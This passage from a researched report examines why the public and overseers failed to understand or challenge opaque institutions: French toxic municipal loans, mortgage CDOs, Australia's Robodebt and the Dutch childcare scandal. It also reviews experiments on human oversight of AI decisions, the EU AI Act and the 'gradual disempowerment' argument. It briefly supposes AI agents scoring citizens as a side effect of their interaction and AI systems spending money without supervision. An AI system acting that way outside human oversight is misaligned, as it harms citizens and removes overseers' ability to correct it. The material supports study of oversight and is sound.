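The researchers studied the next municipal elections, in 2014. Towns on the list already differed from other towns, for example by being poorer and more urban. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that towns near a municipality that had bought shares in Dexia's predecessor in 1994 were more likely to have the loans. They estimated that being on the list made a town 24 percentage points more likely to have a far-left or far-right slate of candidates, reduced the vote share of the mayor's political side by 13 points, and raised that of the far-right Front National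 by about three. A simpler comparison of listed and unlisted towns showed a loss of less than two points for the mayor's side, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Voters seem to have reacted to their town being on the list, not to what was in the contract. Extreme candidates were no more likely to appear where the loans had turned out worst. It also made no difference whether the mayor seeking re-election had signed the loan or inherited it. Daniele and colleagues conclude that voters were punishing mainstream politicians in general. Voters held somebody responsible, but often not the person who had made the decision, which is the sort of rough judgment Lippmann expected from the public.

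It is less clear whether the loans helped mayors while they were secret. Pérignon and Vallée estimate that the loans kept local taxes lower and made the mayor's party more likely to win in 2008. Daniele and colleagues found no such benefit, but used a smaller sample of towns and a different method.

Some towns went to court, and judges at first ruled for several of them because the contracts had not stated the overall annual percentage rate. In July 2014 parliament made such contracts valid retroactively. It also created a fund that paid about half the cost of leaving a loan if the town dropped its lawsuit. Residents covered much of the rest through taxes and lost services. Fajeau, Ligonnière and Mayol (2025) found in *Financial Innovation And Local Governments Investment* that municipalities with these loans cut their investment sharply after the crisis, although the loans had made no difference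 to investment before it.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the French case, one contract contained all the risk, and an expert could have read it in an afternoon. With American mortgage securities, people in different departments each had part of the relevant knowledge.

Banks made these securities through a two-step process called securitization. First they pooled several thousand mortgages, so that investors could buy a claim on the borrowers' combined payments. Then they sliced the pool into claims that took losses in a fixed order. For example, a $100 million pool might have a top slice of $80 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a bottom slice of $5 million. If defaults cost the pool $10 million, the bottom slice loses everything, the middle slice loses a third of its value and the top slice loses nothing. The top slice can therefore be fairly safe even if many of the mortgages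 are not.

Middle slices were harder to sell, so banks gathered them from many pools and sliced them again, creating one kind of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Its safety depended on whether the middle slices would fail separately or together. In a CDO made of ten middle slices, each with a 10% chance of failing completely, the top slice might lose money only if four or more of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 1.3%. If the middle slices can only fail together, for example because of a national fall in house prices, the chance is 10%. Each middle slice is equally risky in both cases, but the top slice is nearly eight times as likely to lose money in the second.

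The tendency to fail together is called correlation. In the essay *End of the World Trade*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes it as "by far the trickiest issue" in valuing a CDO. Nobody could observe correlation directly, so analysts estimated it with a mathematical model they knew was a simplification.

*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) attributes the trouble to how experts had divided up the work. MacKenzie used documents and 87 interviews, mostly with people who had worked in these markets. One group of specialists evaluated mortgage securities and knew about borrowers, house values and how quickly people repay their loans. A second group evaluated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which had originally contained mainly company debt, and knew about correlation. The two groups worked in separate departments at the rating agencies,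 which grade how safe investments are.

When banks began to make CDOs out of mortgage securities, rating agencies rated them in two stages. Mortgage specialists graded each slice of the original mortgage pools. CDO specialists took those grades as given and put them into their own model. Each group did a job it had experience with, but no one was responsible for tracing how a fall in house prices would pass from borrowers through both rounds of slicing to the top of the CDO.

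Banks could also profit from the gap by buying middle slices with mediocre grades, repackaging them, and selling most of the package with the highest grade. This repackaging removed a check that had worked reasonably well. Investors who bought the risky slices of mortgage pools used to examine the loans, because they would be among the first to lose money, and they could refuse a bad pool. CDO managers increasingly replaced these investors. Many of the managers earned fees for putting deals together and passed most of the risk on to others.

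The rating agencies had a reason not to look too closely, since the banks that made the securities also paid for the ratings. But the banks themselves seem to have misjudged the risk. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the top slices and lost tens of billions of dollars on them. If they had understood the danger and were fooling their customers, they would presumably have sold everything they made. Keeping the securities is strong evidence that these banks, as organizations, misjudged the risk, but weaker evidence that their individual traders did, because the traders collected bonuses in the good years and did not have to pay them back.

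An outsider would have found it hard to check the whole chain, since a CDO with 100 slices from pools of 3,000 loans each depends on 300,000 mortgages. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, by Hardie and MacKenzie, examines the limits on how thoroughly anyone could analyze these securities, including limits of computing. Still, Michael Burry, who ran a small investment fund in California, learned enough by reading the documents for mortgage pools in 2004 and 2005. He concluded that many of the loans would fail and made a fortune by betting against them. He had no duty to warn the public, and he could make much more money by betting than by warning people.

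MacKenzie's account depends partly on interviews with people who had reason to blame the structure of their industry rather than themselves, although the agencies' published methods support it. A single department also might not have done better, because it could have understood the risk and approved the securities anyway if the same banks had paid its fees.

### When ignorance pays

| Case | Who could have understood | Who gained from opacity | What opened the way to a challenge |
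|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | The central bank governor, and the IMF by mid-1996 | Operators, early depositors, the ruling party | Default, riots and a new election |
| Caritas | Anyone who knew it had no real investments | Stoica and early depositors | Closure and Stoica's arrest |
| French loans | Banks and well-advised officials | Banks, and mayors facing elections | A leaked file |
| Mortgage securities | Someone who combined the work of both groups of specialists | Banks, rating agencies and CDO managers | Defaults, then inquiries and lawsuits |

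One way to tell confusion from a lack of interest is to look at how people responded when someone explained the problem. Albania's government received a letter every month and did nothing, so more information would probably not have helped. It is harder to tell whether its citizens were confused or uninterested. They ignored the warnings of October 1996, but these came from a government that was also vouching for the biggest companies. New deposits stopped almost immediately after Sude defaulted, even though VEFA and three other companies cut their interest rates to look more respectable.

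The French mayors and American bankers never faced such a clear test, and in their cases the two explanations are hard to separate because one can cause the other. Downs's voters had little to gain from knowledge, but a mayor who had to balance a budget before an election could be worse off for having it, because an honest estimate of the risk might have meant giving up the loan. The mayor therefore had a strong reason not to ask about the risk, and could later say truthfully that they had not understood the loan.

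Pérignon and Vallée therefore propose letting local governments keep using structured loans but requiring them to publish each one and report its current losses in their accounts. These figures would inform mayors who had misunderstood their loans, while mayors who had been counting on voters' ignorance would have to explain the losses at the next election.

The timing of disclosure also matters. In the United States, official inquiries after the crash published internal emails from banks and rating agencies, and in 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits over its ratings. By then, millions of families had lost their homes. French voters learned about the loans when many of the loans still had decades to run, so their towns could still try to get out, but the price depended on how markets had moved since the mayor signed. Lyon paid €425 million to leave loans with a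 face value of €217 million.

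## Evidence on human oversight of automated decisions in government

At the rating agencies, nobody had the job of checking the whole chain from mortgage to CDO. Governments that automate decisions usually do assign someone to check them, such as a caseworker who can overrule the computer or a tribunal that hears appeals. In Australia and the Netherlands, these checks failed for years while welfare agencies demanded money that people did not owe. Researchers have since tested how well people notice a computer's mistakes when their task is to check its work.

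### Counting government AI

The US government publishes a list of its AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects from federal agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. The growth rate is less certain than the total, because CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 2,133, which would make the increase 69%. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the rise was probably due to both better reporting and new uses, and also to NASA.

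Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the listed uses, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many are mundane, such as summarizing documents or answering questions in a chat window. Agencies labeled 445 uses "high-impact", which roughly means that the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, including a tool that summarizes patients' clinical data.

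An agency with a high-impact system must test it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies do this. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which compiles the agencies' own answers, finds that for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no answer. A blank answer does not prove that a safeguard is missing, but someone who wants to appeal learns nothing from it.

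The list also has gaps, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets other agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. The list counts systems rather than the people they affect, so Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people, would have been a single entry.

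Europe has no complete equivalent. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a collection of 686 public-sector AI cases in 2022. Its researchers gathered the cases themselves, so the number reflects what they could find. The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. These sources show that AI is common in government on both continents, but they don't measure what share of decisions it influences.

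### How Robodebt invented debts

Australians on unemployment benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the government reduces each payment based on those earnings. The tax office has employers' figures, but usually for a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the two sets of figures under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If the figures did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the system often spread the year's income evenly across two-week periods and calculated a debt from the average.

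Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar over $100 that the person earns in that fortnight. (The real rules were similar but more complicated.) A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives the full $500 each time. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. The system would have calculated:

income for the year = 13 × $2,000 = $26,000

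average income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

benefit due at that income = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

alleged debt = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

She owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight, and people who move in and out of work do not.

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years, but a compliance officer would normally investigate a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five or more years old. The department had handled about 20,000 of these cases a year, but in late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The first letters did not give the phone number of the team responsible.

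### How Australians exposed it

Many recipients quickly saw the figures were wrong, because they remembered when they had been out of work. Others paid because they could not find their payslips or assumed the government must be right. In early 2017 volunteers started the website #NotMyDebt, where people could compare cases and discover they all had the same problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal departments, examined the scheme that year but did not call it unlawful.

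Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member who had heard welfare appeals for decades, ruled in March 2017 that average income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal. It canceled or recalculated the debt in the case at hand and kept averaging other people's income. Carney made several more rulings of this kind, and the government did not reappoint him when his term ended that September.

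Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the question to the Federal Court in 2019. Its first client was Madeleine Masterton, a nurse whose alleged debt was about $4,000. After she sued, the department recalculated the debt and found that she owed nothing, which left little for the court to decide. The second client, Deanna Amato, learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. The department cleared her debt too, but her lawyers kept the case going by claiming interest on the refund. In November 2019, a few days after it stopped relying on averages alone, the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis.

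By 2021, when a judge approved the settlement of a class action, Australia's Robodebt scheme had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid something. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported in 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned about income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and that officials had misled the Ombudsman. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

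Anyone who could divide by 26 could have understood the error, and many people did, but stopping it still took over four years. Victims needed a lawyer and a court to get a ruling that applied to everyone, and the department could avoid such a ruling by giving in to whoever complained most effectively. Ministers also expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, so officials had a strong reason not to look for faults.

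### Why Dutch parents could not find out what they had done wrong

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance toward childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. For years it interpreted the law as letting it reclaim the whole allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance covered €9,000, the parents had to pay the remaining €1,000. If they could prove payment of only €900, the tax office could demand the whole €9,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

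The tax office also looked for fraud, often by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the Dutch government, reported on 232 families who had used one agency and lost their allowance in 2014. Officials had stopped the payments before establishing that any of these parents had done anything wrong. They then asked for documents without explaining which were missing or why those already sent were not good enough. Some parents sent the same papers several times.

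Appealing did not help much. Parents who asked for their files waited a long time, and some received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. The tax office also withheld relevant documents from judges. Parents it labeled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little or no evidence, could not get a normal repayment plan.

From 2013 the tax office used a computer model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past cases to give each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, these officials got no information about why an application had scored high, so they could not tell parents the reason. The model was only one cause of the scandal. Fraud teams picked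 out many families by other means, and the all-or-nothing rule caused much of the harm.

The parents were heard after others took up their case. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many clients of one childcare agency had the same problem. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the next month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

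### A court that could not see inside the system

A challenge to another Dutch system succeeded while many of these parents were still fighting. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies combine records on work, taxes, housing, benefits and other subjects to look for people who might be committing fraud. The government used it in a few mostly poor neighborhoods. Residents did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them, and officials would not reveal which indicators it used, because they thought fraudsters would adapt.

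Civil rights organizations, the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers sued the state. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges could not check how the system chose people either, and they counted this against the state because they could not be satisfied that the system avoided discrimination or that the intrusion was justified. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

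The groups that sued over SyRI did not have to understand how it worked, because their main argument was that no outsider could. A parent who appealed over childcare allowance had a much harder task, because they had to prove that one decision was wrong without knowing the reasons for it. The groups also had lawyers and could challenge the law as a whole, and SyRI was a small program that the government could do without. The ruling did not help parents whose allowance the tax office had stopped.

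All three systems were far simpler than current AI, but they show how badly oversight can fail even when a system is easy to understand. Robodebt relied on division, and the Dutch childcare model only scored applications. Today's systems can read a whole case file, write the decision letter and carry out several steps without waiting for instructions. They may also interact with one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents in a welfare system give people social scores as a side effect of their interaction. Nobody has observed this in a real agency.

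### What a reviewer needs

A person can check an automated decision properly only under certain conditions.

- Information: The reviewer has to see the facts of the case and the reasons for the computer's answer. The Dutch officials had a score without reasons.
- Competence: The reviewer has to know enough about the rules and the system to recognize a wrong answer. Carney knew that a debt had to be proved fortnight by fortnight.
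- Time: If a proper check of each Robodebt letter had taken an hour, 20,000 letters a week would have kept more than 500 people busy full-time.
- Authority: The reviewer has to be able to change the outcome. Carney could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the scheme.
- A reason to disagree: The reviewer must have something to gain from finding a mistake, or at least nothing to lose. An official whose managers count savings or closed cases has little reason to look for one.

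Even when all of these conditions hold, a reviewer can add more errors than they correct. Suppose a system decides 98 of every 100 cases correctly. A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects one case, but if they also overrule 5% of the correct decisions, they add about five new errors. An agency therefore has to check whether its staff are overruling incorrect decisions and leaving correct ones in place, because how often they overrule the computer doesn't show whether oversight works.

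Governments have seldom asked for evidence that human oversight of automated decisions works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded from the research available at the time that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expected. The policies could even make matters worse, because an agency could defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the human who signed off on it, and that person then took the blame. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public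 review both.

### Testing the reviewers

Newer experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, professionals said they often put their company's interests and their own experience ahead of fairness. They probably had enough information to judge each applicant, but a bias that affects one decision in ten is hard to detect from a single case.

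In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labeling task. Those who had to correct any error they reported put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A benefits office can easily discourage corrections by making them extra work, for example if an employee can approve the computer's decision with one click but has to write a page to overrule it.

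Training alone does not solve the problem. In another 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered judging its output. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got correct advice. They had the authority to ignore the advice and much of the competence they needed to judge it.

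Other studies are more encouraging. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a computer model gave each call a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the model to show some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some of the scores. They could compare the score with the details of the call and the family's records.

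The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found in 2023 that people in the Netherlands trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert who gave the same advice. This was true of 1,345 civil servants whom they tested shortly after the childcare scandal. The scandal may have made officials more careful, so the result could differ in a country that has not had a similar scandal.

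These experiments suggest that people catch errors when they have their own information about the case and when disagreeing takes little extra work. There is less evidence about the decisions that caused the scandals, because none of the three experiments from 2025 tested welfare officials with real caseloads and a manager waiting for results. Such officials know the rules better than a volunteer labeling data but are under more pressure, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

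### Why people feel they lose control

Citizens rarely see any of this checking, so how they feel about automated government depends largely on what they hear about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the effect of different descriptions on about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short texts, on taxes, welfare and bail. Some texts described human officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and stressed the benefits. The rest described the same benefits and added one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI and lose its skilled staff, that people would have trouble challenging the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

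After each text, people rated their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale. One statement was that "anonymous forces" beyond their control make decisions that affect their lives.

| What people read about | Feeling of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to understand | 5.43 |
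| AI with benefits, but hard to do without | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits of AI raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also made them feel less in control. When the text mentioned a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials, and about two-thirds of people wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a government that wins support for AI because the technology is efficient, uses more of it, and then loses trust when people notice that they can no longer challenge AI decisions or manage without AI. Such dependence is plausible because, as Caputo points out, the US government is cutting its expert staff just as it adopts AI.

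The experiment measured how people felt and did not test whether they knew how to challenge a decision. It also did not include a text about human officials who refuse to explain themselves, like those at the Dutch tax office. Such a text might have made people feel just as powerless, so the results do not show that people mind opaque computers more than opaque bureaucrats. The texts described hypothetical systems, which people may judge differently from a real one that has just paid their tax refund early.

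In these results, advertising the benefits of AI raises trust and being frank about its risks lowers it, so officials who want public support have a reason to mention only the benefits. The French mayors had a similar reason to say nothing about their loans. Wuttke and colleagues nevertheless advise governments to be open about the risks and what they are doing to reduce them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

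The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps public authorities decide who gets benefits or whether to take them back, as well as many uses in policing, migration, schools and hiring.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule on human oversight. A company that supplies a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

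- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on computers
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule it
- stop it safely

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, the law requires at least two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for police and border control.

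Article 14 deals fairly well with information and authority. Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or gives overseers a reason to disagree. Being aware of overreliance is also a weak safeguard, since the doctors in Qazi's experiment had just taken a course on judging AI output. The EU has meanwhile relaxed a related duty. Organizations originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to support its development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

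The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses the output of a listed high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played and the main elements of the decision. A Dutch parent could have used such an explanation to find out which document was missing. People would still have to appeal in the ordinary way, because Article 86 does not give them a right to a new decision.

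The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. The Dutch childcare model, which learned from past cases, would probably have counted as high-risk.

Most of these protections are not yet available. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The dates are now:

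| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 (oversight) | Listed uses, such as benefits, policing and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 (oversight) | AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 (explanation) | Listed uses, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in practice |

Article 86 has two dates because the Omnibus left its official date unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk. The European Commission explained this effect to national governments while the Omnibus was still a proposal, in slides that appear in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The final law has the same effect.

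If an authority is already using a high-risk system when the rules begin to apply, the system does not have to comply until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. This grace period covers nearly the whole Act, so people may also have to wait until then for an explanation of a decision that involved such a system. An agency that installs a benefits system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies to it.

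Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in favor of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check must explain, in a way the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, has published an argument that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may add little in practice because it overlaps with this right. Article 86 would help most when an official makes the final decision with advice from AI, because the GDPR right may not apply there. The Dutch tax office used its risk model this way, with an official reviewing each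 high score.

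## Whether the historical lessons carry over to AI

The EU AI Act and similar laws assume that human oversight of AI needs protection. History seems to offer an argument for this:

1. When institutions change quickly, people lose track of how they work.
2. People who have lost track of an institution are less able to challenge it.
3. AI makes institutions change more quickly.
4. So people will lose oversight of institutions that use AI, unless governments protect it.

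The evidence from Britain, the post-communist countries and finance supports only a narrower version of the first two steps. The third step is a claim about AI, and historical evidence alone cannot settle it.

### What rapid change takes away

German reunification is the best test of the first step, because West Germans show how much people knew without a rapid change. In 2009, 55% of East Germans got at least one of three basic financial questions wrong, but so did 42% of West Germans. Communism and reunification together can explain only about 13 of those 55 percentage points, and some of the 13 may come from differences that existed before the war. Most of the ignorance was therefore the ordinary kind that Lippmann and Downs expected.

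Rapid change did more damage to practical understanding, because much of what Soviet citizens knew about getting by became useless within months. It also left people without experienced intermediaries. This hurt Russians with vouchers more than East Germans, who could turn to established western banks.

A welfare agency that adopts AI could cause both kinds of loss. Claimants may know which documents a caseworker wants to see, and their advisers may know which arguments work on appeal. If software starts making the decisions, both groups may have to relearn how to deal with the agency. But most claimants never knew how the agency calculated their benefit, so they would not lose that knowledge when it adopts AI.

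### Aiming a challenge

The best support for the second step is Javeline's survey of unpaid Russian workers, which found that those who blamed somebody specific were more likely to have protested. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, describe an older case, taken from the historian William Cronon, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so buyers did not have to inspect it themselves. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought grain from farmers and stored it, learned to profit from the boundaries between grades.

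Suppose wheat that scores at least 80 out of 100 counts as top grade and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while anything lower sells for $0.80. An elevator owner buys one bushel that scores 90 and another that scores 70, for $1.80 in total. The owner mixes them into two bushels that score 80 and sells those for $2.00. The owner has described the grain correctly at every stage. Farmers felt that the elevators were stealing from them, but they could not easily explain how this technical system hurt them, so they had trouble organizing against it. Farrell and Shalizi think people today may "flounder" in the same way when they try to describe what AI is doing to them.

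The farmers won regulation even though they had trouble explaining the system. Illinois put grain inspection in Chicago under state officials in 1871, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to cap what grain elevators charged.

In other cases, understanding made little difference to the result. The Gloucestershire weavers knew exactly how their employers were getting around the law but still lost. French voters punished the mayors' side although they knew almost nothing about their towns' loan contracts. Understanding mostly helps people challenge the right rule or person. Whether they win depends more on votes, money, courts and allies.

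### Slow adoption and sudden updates

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organizations will adapt to it much more slowly, and that this will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may soon suggest new drugs much faster than chemists can, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies in this sense.

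If they are right, citizens will have more time to learn about AI in government than news from AI companies suggests. But a government can deliberately remove the human bottleneck. The Australian department behind Robodebt increased its caseload roughly fiftyfold once it stopped having staff investigate each mismatch.

AI also allows a kind of change that industrial Britain did not have. An agency might take five years to install an AI system but only one night to replace the model inside it. The new model could then weigh evidence differently in every case, while the law, the forms and the office all look the same. By contrast, to change poor relief in 1834, Parliament had to debate and pass an Act that anyone could read. So the third step is doubtful as a claim that AI will speed up institutional change in general, but AI does make it possible to change institutions more suddenly and less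 visibly.

### When institutions stop needing people

In the historical cases, governments and employers usually needed something from the people they governed or employed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI may remove this need. In their account, people have kept institutions working roughly in their interest both explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and implicitly, because states and companies cannot function without human work, taxes and cooperation. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. About 60% of US GDP still goes to labor.

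If AI did most of the work, the implicit kind of influence would weaken in at least three places:

- Taxes: A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would lose less money if its citizens were sick, uneducated or idle.
- Force: Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order or desert. Autonomous weapons and surveillance systems would give a government less reason to worry about this.
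- Law: If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, people might be unable to deal with the legal system without AI.

All of this could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little say in what happens, and a worse one, in which people struggle to get food and land because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. They think the process could end in human extinction, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

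Albania's government resigned in 1997 after most of its soldiers and police had deserted, which shows how much implicit influence can matter. An automated security force would not have deserted. British workers also won unions, inspectors and votes over decades in which employers could not run their mills without their labour. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the earlier transitions are too encouraging as models for AI, because people had time to catch up with their institutions while they still had something to bargain with.

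The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is a high-income country. But Saudis cannot vote out their national government, so they fit the milder outcome quite well. The paper proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can make the problem worse, because a state that collects and distributes the profits from AI gains power over the people who depend on the payments.

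Some evidence points the other way. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. British factory children had no vote or union, but in 1833 they got legal limits on their working hours, before adult men did, because others campaigned for them. Explicit influence can therefore protect people the economy does not need or who cannot bargain for themselves. But retired people and children have always lived among workers the state needed, so these examples cannot show what would happen if it needed hardly anyone.

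Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures could show whether people's bargaining power is shrinking before governments begin to act on the change.

### Another stage of industrialization

Farrell and Shalizi are more comfortable with the historical comparison. They think the Industrial Revolution never ended, and that AI is another stage of it. In their view, AI resembles markets and bureaucracies because all three summarize a world too complicated for anyone to follow in detail. A price summarizes the supply of tin, a grade summarizes a carload of wheat, and a language model summarizes an enormous collection of text. People fight over what each summary leaves out because the choice makes some of them richer and others poorer.

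Developers train AI models to do well on average, which tends to make them less reliable in rare cases. The political scientist Daniel Berliner has pointed out that this affects how well AI can review public comments. AI can sort thousands of letters into common themes but is poor at noticing a new and specific point. An official who used it to summarize the letters on the Volcker Rule would have learned that most writers wanted a tough rule, but might have missed Occupy the SEC's warning about repos.

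Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will simply strengthen whoever is at the top. Chinese leaders, for example, already struggle to learn what local officials are doing, because the officials manipulate the statistics. If the leaders asked an AI system to assess those officials instead, the officials would have reason to manipulate the documents it reads. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to find ways to resist and exploit the new systems, as they did with the old ones.

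Part of this case depends on the weaknesses of current models, which may not last, but another part would apply even to better models. During the Depression, American officials had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and spending money in ways that would revive the economy. A more accurate model could predict the results of each choice, but somebody would still have to decide which results mattered more. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this and still worry that the public would no longer make the decision.

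### Cheaper explanations

The historical comparison may also be too pessimistic, because no earlier technology could answer a citizen's questions about an institution. Caputo gives the example of someone denied disability benefits. A standard denial letter cites obscure regulations. With AI, an agency could cheaply write a letter explaining that the medical evidence did not rule out desk work, listing the jobs an expert thought the person could still do, and describing what evidence might win an appeal.

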